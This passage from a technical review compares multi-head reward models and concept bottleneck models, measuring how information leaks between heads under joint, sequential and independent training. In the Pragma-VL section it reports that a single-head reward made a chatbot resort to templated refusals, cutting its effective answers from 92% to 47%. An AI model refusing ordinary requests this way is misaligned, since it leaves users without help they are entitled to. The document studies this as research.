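μ'w1 + μ'w2 + ... + μ'wK ≥ 0,

or in words, that the attribute heads' total score is on average at least as high for preferred answers as for rejected ones. A single attribute can go the other way. This is reasonable for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. It is less safe for helpfulness and harmlessness, which can call for opposite answers.

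The main theorem says that a high preference score guarantees a certain minimum for the average attribute score:

average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε,

where c and ε are constants. The proof splits each attribute head into a multiple of the preference score and a remainder. The constant c comes from the multiples, and ε limits how far the remainders can pull the average down. But the remainder is the only thing that makes an attribute head more than a rescaled preference score. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the attribute heads have the least to say for themselves. It also concerns only a minimum, so of two answers, the one with the higher preference score can still have the lower attribute average.

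According to a companion theorem, each head has a lower mean squared error after joint training than after separate training, given enough data. Every label adds information about the trunk's weights, which makes the estimates less variable. The proof assumes that the trunk has enough capacity to fit all the tasks. The one-unit trunk's error comes from a lack of capacity, so more labels wouldn't reduce it.

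The experiments support the claim about accuracy. The table gives average scores on RewardBench for heads trained alone and then jointly.

| Trunk and number of preference pairs | Preference head | Attribute heads |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2 → 71.0 | 55.8 → 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 → 72.8 | 50.6 → 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5 → 77.8 | 66.0 → 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 → 79.8 | 76.3 → 80.7 |

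Joint training helped in all eight comparisons. In another test, which varied the loss weights, it did slightly worse than training separate models only when one loss was weighted 10 or 100 times as heavily as the other.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a preference model and an attribute model independently, with separate encoders, and averaged their scores. When they used this average to choose the best of many answers, it did worse than the preference model alone because the attribute model was weak. SMORM did better than either.

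### More accurate but less separate

A head can become more accurate while becoming less distinct from another head. Suppose helpfulness and correctness are each the sum of a shared general quality q, with variance 1, and an independent part, with variance 0.25. Their true correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.8. If each head is trained separately on a few ratings and outputs its attribute plus independent noise of variance 1, its mean squared error is 80% of the attribute's variance, and the two heads' outputs correlate at 1/2.25 = 0.44.

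Now suppose that joint training on many preference pairs teaches both heads to output q. Each head's error in predicting its own attribute falls sharply, to 0.25/1.25 = 20%. But because the heads are identical, they can never show that an answer is more helpful than it is correct.

SMORM's real heads changed in a more complicated way. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, includes pairs of answers in the same style that differ in key information, which comes close to an intervention on correctness alone. Zhang and colleagues report how much higher each attribute head scored the better answer, on average:

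| Head | Attribute heads trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Correctness | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Coherence | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Complexity | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Before joint training, the correctness head didn't respond to correctness on average, and the complexity head responded to it more than any other head did. After joint training, the correctness head responded strongly and the complexity head barely responded. The variance of the complexity differences also fell from 1.29 to 0.11. In this case, sharing a trunk seems to have stopped correctness from leaking into the complexity head.

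It may also have created one in the coherence head, which now responds about two-thirds as strongly as the correctness head, even though a false statement can be coherent. The helpfulness head responds as strongly as the correctness head, which is easier to defend because wrong information is rarely helpful.

Heads on one trunk can also keep separate roles when their goals conflict. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) trained a chatbot with several output heads on a shared trunk. When helpfulness and honesty conflicted, the helpfulness head gave the most helpful answers and the honesty head the most honest ones. These heads write answers instead of scoring them, so the result is only weak evidence about reward heads.

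### Three designs for images and text

*Pragma-VL* compares three reward models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text. GPT-4o rated each training answer's helpfulness and harmlessness from −2 to 2 and assigned each rating a weight for that query. The total score is the weighted sum of the two ratings.

The single-head model predicts only the total. The parallel model has heads for helpfulness, harmlessness and the total, all trained together with the trunk. For the sequential model, the researchers first train the trunk together with the helpfulness and harmlessness heads, then freeze all three and train a small network that turns the two scores into a total.

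The accuracies below are for pairs of answers whose labels differ by at least 2 points. The researchers then used each model's total as the reward for training a chatbot. The win rates compare each trained chatbot with the original on the BeaverTails-V test, so 50% means no change.

| | Single | Sequential | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, helpfulness | – | 92.6% | 94.6% |
| Accuracy, harmlessness | – | 87.9% | 92.6% |
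| Accuracy, total | 79.1% | 85.5% | 96.3% |
| Chatbot's win rate, helpfulness | 13.9% | 51.4% | 62.7% |
| Chatbot's win rate, harmlessness | 29.1% | 52.6% | 67.9% |
| Successful attacks (48.8% before training) | 37.3% | 48.5% | 31.7% |

The parallel model was best on every row. The sequential reward barely changed the chatbot. The single-head reward made the chatbot more resistant to attacks, apparently mainly because it resorted to templated refusals. On another test, its share of effective answers fell from 92% to 47%.

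The sequential model's total may be weak because of freezing, or because its final network receives the two scores but not the query, on which the correct weights depend. Under the labelling rules, a bare refusal gets −1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. Its total should be −1 if the question was innocent and 0 if it was dangerous, but the network receives the same inputs in both cases. The helpfulness and harmlessness heads don't have this limitation, and their gaps are smaller, at 2.0 and 4.7 points.

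The chatbot comparison may be uneven too. The parallel model's results are identical to those of the full Pragma-VL system, which includes extra training on visual risks before reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't report whether the other two chatbots had this training. Without it, the parallel reward still produced win rates of 58.5% for helpfulness and 65.1% for harmlessness, so the extra training can't explain the whole lead.

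None of the three designs gives helpfulness and harmlessness separate encoders. In both the sequential and the parallel model, the two heads share a trunk and train it together, so the comparison can't show whether separate encoders would reduce leakage. Reinforcement learning can't show this either, because the parallel model's total comes from a head that reads the trunk directly, and the chatbot could learn just as well from that total if the helpfulness and harmlessness heads leaked heavily into each other.

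## Concept bottleneck models: measured leakage when gradients are stopped

Concept bottleneck models, a family of image classifiers, come closer to a clean test of gradient stopping than ArmoRM or Pragma-VL, because in both of those models the trunk had learned from overall scores or from both components' ratings before the researchers froze it. In a concept bottleneck model, an encoder predicts named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and bill shape, and a final layer predicts a label, such as the species, from those concepts alone. Named reward heads that feed a total have the same form, with components as the concepts and the total as the label.

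Some language-model graders also have this form. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a language model answers a fixed list of questions, giving a probability for each answer. A rule then turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an agent may take its next action.

Two differences affect how well these results apply to reward networks. Concepts are usually yes-or-no, whereas a reward component such as fuel cost is an amount. The classifier also learns its final layer, whereas most reward networks add up the heads' outputs. A sum can't learn to exploit information hidden in the heads, but training on the total can distort the heads' outputs to make the sum fit better.

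### Three ways to train

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) compares three training regimes:

- **Joint:** the encoder and final layer train together on the label loss plus λ times the concept loss.
- **Sequential:** the encoder trains on the concept labels alone. The final layer then learns to predict the label from the encoder's outputs.
- **Independent:** the encoder trains in the same way, but the final layer learns from the true concepts and sees the encoder's outputs only at test time.

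In the last two regimes, the label's gradient never reaches the encoder. Joint training approaches sequential training as λ grows. At λ = 0, it resembles RD2, which learns its components from the total reward alone. ArmoRM is roughly sequential, since its gate was trained on preferences after the heads were fixed.

Stopping the gradient modestly lowers accuracy. On bird photographs, the error was 19.9% with joint training, 24.3% with sequential training and 24.0% with independent training. On knee X-rays, joint and sequential training tied. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) put concept bottlenecks in agents that cook together in a simulated kitchen, and the version with a stopped gradient earned about as much reward as the joint one. The paper takes this as reassurance that the concepts in the joint version didn't carry extra information, but the reassurance is weak because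 a model with a stopped gradient can also leak.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by training models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays using only one of ten medical concepts at a time. They compared each model with predictions made from the true value of its concept. A model that predicts the grade better than the true value does must be using other information. The table shows the root mean square error, with the first column averaged over the ten concepts.

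| | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concepts | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The joint models were far more accurate than their one concept alone allows. Margeloiu and colleagues describe the sequential models as performing similarly to the true concepts, but in their figures the sequential model had a slightly lower error for nine of the ten concepts and tied on the other. On average, its advantage was about a fifth of the joint model's. Stopping the gradient therefore seems to have removed most, but not all, of the leakage here.

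Ordinary accuracy, in the second column, can't reveal this because the joint and sequential models tie when all ten concepts are used. Both are much less accurate than a predictor given the true concepts, because the encoder makes mistakes.

### Leakage through concepts that are irrelevant to the label

The remaining leakage can be large. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a sequential model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Its only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were therefore always false. A final layer that used only those true values would be right half the time, but the model was right 69% of the time.

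The extra information came from the scores' exact values. Concept scores of 0.01 and 0.03 both mean "not a 4", but the image that scored 0.03 looks a little more like a 4. The score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else, so it also reflects where the image lies among the other digits. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues found the same effect with concepts defined by random boundaries, and it grew as they added more concepts.

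A head that scores an answer's safety as a probability could leak in the same way. Two harmless answers might score 0.97 and 0.99 because the second is more polite, and a later layer could use the difference to reward politeness under the name "safety".

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, reports a more extreme case. Park shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that they carried no information about any image, and retrained several models to sort images into 100 classes, where guessing would be right 1% of the time. One was a label-free model, which learns its concepts from another model's ratings instead of human labels. It has a frozen backbone, a layer of 892 continuous concept scores, and a final layer trained afterwards, so the class label's gradient reached neither the backbone nor the concept scores. The model still reached 65.3% accuracy, about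 the same as with the correct concept labels, so its accuracy did not depend on whether the scores matched the concepts they were named after.

ArmoRM also puts continuous heads on a frozen trunk, but it has only nineteen heads, which leaves much less room for hidden information. The same test could be applied to ArmoRM by shuffling the ratings among the answers, refitting the heads and the gate, and measuring how well the total reward still predicts preferences.

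Gradient routing, a method from 2024, is a more selective form of gradient stopping. It masks gradients so that chosen data train only chosen parts of a network. An engineer could let drives in which only fuel cost varied train one part, and drives in which only risk varied train another. Such drives are rare when the correlation between fuel cost and risk is 0.9. Routing also doesn't limit what each part can respond to, so if risk predicts fuel cost in the data routed to the fuel part, that part can still learn to use risk.

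### Two leakage scores

Parisini and colleagues measure two kinds of leakage. Let c_i be a true concept, ĉ_i the model's score for it, y the label, and H entropy. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a score carries about the label:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)).

Interconcept leakage is the normalised form of excess shared information:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i)H(c_j))).

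A model's overall scores are averages over its concepts and pairs of concepts. A nearest-neighbour method estimates the mutual information between two quantities. For each example, it finds the distance to the third-nearest neighbour, measured on both quantities together, then counts how many examples lie within that distance on each quantity separately. Lower counts indicate that the two quantities depend more on each other.

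For a reward that is the sum of two components, the two kinds of leakage are closely related. The ridge head from the driving example, 0.725 x1 + 0.225 x2, has 0.62 nats more information about the total reward than true fuel cost does, and its excess shared information with the risk head is 0.61 nats. For continuous heads, the plain difference in nats is safer than the normalised scores because the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its units.

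Both scores count negative differences as zero. They would therefore miss the leak in the decorrelated fuel head, because its excess shared information is negative and it carries less information about the total than true fuel cost does.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead uses a conditional measure, I(y; ĉ | c), which is the information that the scores add about the label once the hard, yes-or-no concepts are known. This measure is always zero for a reward that is exactly the sum of its components, because the true components already determine the total. A version for a single head, I(r2; h1 | r1), would work better. It measures roughly what the conditional penalty is meant to remove and also detects a head with a swapped name, but it needs the same accurate component labels.

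### What raises the scores

Parisini and colleagues found that both leakage scores fell as they increased λ, the weight on the concept labels, but levelled off above zero. The lowest level was higher for models that pass on unbounded scores than for those that pass on probabilities. When λ rose above about 10, some models stopped learning the label properly or began to leak more again.

Accurate concept predictions didn't guarantee low leakage. On images of coloured shapes, models with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 both predicted essentially every concept and label correctly. When the researchers replaced the models' scores with the true concepts, the λ = 0.1 model still got every label right, but the λ = 0.01 model got only about a third right, because its final layer relied on information that the true concepts don't contain. Across eight datasets, concept-task leakage correlated with this kind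 of loss of accuracy at between 0.49 and 0.84. Interconcept leakage correlated with it at between 0.41 and 0.86, and that correlation was statistically significant in five of the eight datasets.

Two other causes of leakage matter for rewards. Removing some of the concepts that the label depends on increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear final layer for a label that isn't a linear function of the concepts increased it in 7 of 9. A plain sum is even more restrictive than a linear layer. If speeding counts double near a school, or if passengers' comfort affects the total but has no head, joint training can lower its loss by encoding the missing part in the fuel or risk head. When the heads are trained on exact component labels and get no gradient from the total, encoding it there doesn't lower their loss.

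These experiments cover joint and independent training. Parisini and colleagues rely on Mahinpei and colleagues for the claim that sequential training leaks about as much as joint training. The digit experiment shows that sequential models leak but doesn't compare the amounts, and the knee X-ray results suggest that sequential models leak much less than joint ones.

### Scores from a 2026 benchmark

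Skirzyński and colleagues built a benchmark in which models sort pictures of robots into two types, Glorps and Drents, by their body parts. They report leakage scores for four designs on a concept set that leaves out the general shape of the feet, which the robot's type depends on.

They also tested whether the final layer depends on leaked information by replacing some of a model's concept outputs with the model's own yes-or-no answers. None of the answers changed, so any loss of accuracy comes from losing whatever else the outputs carried. The last column shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots whose outputs they replaced.

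| Model | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Change with own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic embeddings | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 |

On average, a concept score in the standard model carries more information about the label than the true concept does, by 5.2% of the label's entropy. The model's concept detectors are linear heads on a shared trunk, much like reward heads, and were trained only on concept labels. This result is therefore evidence that some leakage survives gradient stopping, although it comes from a single training run. Some of the measured leakage may be estimation error, because setting negative differences to zero leaves only the positive errors to raise the average.

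The standard model lost no accuracy with its own answers, so its final layer apparently didn't use the extra information to predict the label. That information could still mislead a person who reads the scores.

The concept-embedding model represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number, and its leakage scores are about twice as high. The two models differ in more than where the gradient stops, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stopping it.

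The energy-based model scores almost zero for a different reason. Before anyone corrects a concept, it predicts the label from the image without using its concepts. Pragma-VL's parallel model could score almost zero in the same way, because it computes its total without using the helpfulness and harmlessness heads.

### Hard concepts

A hard concept model rounds each concept score to yes or no before passing it to the final layer. This prevents leakage in the digit experiment, where every rounded score would be no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested datasets whose concepts are unrelated to the label. Models with soft scores were highly accurate, but using hard concepts reduced accuracy to near 50%, which is chance level.

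Rounding also discards the model's uncertainty. To recover it, the same work averages many rounded predictions, each made with dropout switched on. Accuracy stayed near 50% on the uninformative datasets. But the average is again a number between 0 and 1, so it could carry extra information wherever the rounded predictions disagree.

When the concepts describe the label well, using hard concepts reduces accuracy only slightly. In Park's experiments, switching from soft to hard concepts lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on birds, 0.8 on a ten-class image task and 1.3 on a 100-class task.

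Rounding loses more information when a reward component is an amount. If fuel cost has a normal distribution, a yes-or-no version split at the mean keeps only 64% of its variance. Rounding also leaves some leakage, because the rounded answer can still depend on the wrong cause. Parisini and colleagues treat hard models as free of leakage by definition, since a rounded score has no room for extra detail, but rounding the two ridge heads only lowers their excess shared information from 0.61 to 0.14 nats. The rounded fuel head is wrong on about 3% of drives in training and about 10% once fuel and risk are uncorrelated, because high risk can still change its answer to "high fuel".

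Mahinpei and colleagues add that many hard (yes-or-no) concepts together can carry more information than their names suggest. Even a modest number of random hard concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digit images.

### Modelling dependence between concepts

Standard concept models predict each concept separately, even though many concepts occur together. Park's model uses the dependence. It assigns each image a probability of belonging to each of K hidden groups, such as "uniformly black birds", and treats the concepts as independent within a group:

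p(c | x) = Σk πk(x) Πj p(c_j | k, x),

where πk(x) is the probability of group k for image x. If a user corrects one concept, the group probabilities change, and so do the predictions for the other concepts.

The new model showed no sign of leakage in the shuffled-label test on 100 classes, even though every concept influences the others. It scored 1.0%, the same as guessing and as an ordinary hard model. A rival that models dependence between concepts with a Gaussian distribution scored 5.0%. Supplying the true concepts raised the accuracy of all three models but sharply lowered that of the label-free model. The new model also predicted concepts more accurately than the ordinary hard model, with 96.1% correct on birds compared with 95.2%.

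Modelling dependence therefore need not leak label information to the final layer. This result is partly due to the hard concepts, since the ordinary hard model passes the same test.

However, neither test measures cross-sensitivity. In Park's example of the method, people who wear earrings are more likely to wear a necklace, so confirming the earrings raises the predicted chance of a necklace. A fuel head built this way would raise its estimate whenever it detected a hazard, which is correct only while hazards and fuel are correlated as they were in training.

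### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model that uses nothing else can't be accurate. Leakage is "benign", in this account, when the missing information is kept in a separate part of the representation, so that correcting a concept changes only that concept's part. To encourage this, training adds a loss on the label predicted when all concepts are set to their true values.

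The main example classifies 200 bird species using 22 of 112 concepts. One model adds 500 unnamed outputs to the 22 named ones and reaches 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independent model without them. The two models predict the named concepts about equally well. Their final layers are also similar, sharing an average of 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species, compared with 4.5 for two independent models that differ only in their random seed. Without the added loss, the figure is 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that it is unclear in what sense the leaky model is less interpretable.

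The argument about accuracy is convincing, and it applies to human preferences, which no short list of attributes covers completely. But the example supports having unnamed outputs, not having a fuel head that contains information about risk. Someone who reads the fuel head needs its output to depend on fuel alone, so the unnamed outputs help that reader only if they keep other information out of the fuel head. The accuracy of the named concepts can't confirm that they do, as the coloured shapes showed.

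Someone reading a whole bar chart also needs to know how much of the total the named bars explain, which the five largest weights don't show. Suppose a species' score gives a weight of 1 to five named concepts, 0.2 to each of the 500 unnamed outputs and 0 to the rest, and that all the outputs vary independently by the same amount. The five largest weights all belong to named concepts, but the unnamed outputs produce 80% of the variation in the score.

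Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain an incomplete label either, and that a partial explanation is still useful. That is fair if the chart has a bar for "other", but less so for concept embeddings, where the vector for a named concept also contains the extra information and a chart would show it under that concept's name.

An unnamed output may not stay separate from the named ones, either. Mahinpei and colleagues jointly trained a model on a label that depends on three independent concepts, only two of them named. They measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The true values of the two named concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, but the model reached 0.999 by encoding the third concept in its scores for the other two. Adding an unnamed output didn't solve the problem. That output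 didn't reliably capture the third concept, and it sometimes carried information about the named ones. The experiment didn't include Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, which might have helped.

A reward designer could add an "other" head and stop gradients so that the named heads learn only from their own labels. The total would train only the "other" head, on whatever the named heads leave unexplained. This would keep missing components out of the named heads, but it wouldn't correct leakage between them. The two ridge heads already add up to 95% of the total, so the "other" head would learn the remaining 5%, and the fuel head would keep its weight of 0.225 on risk.
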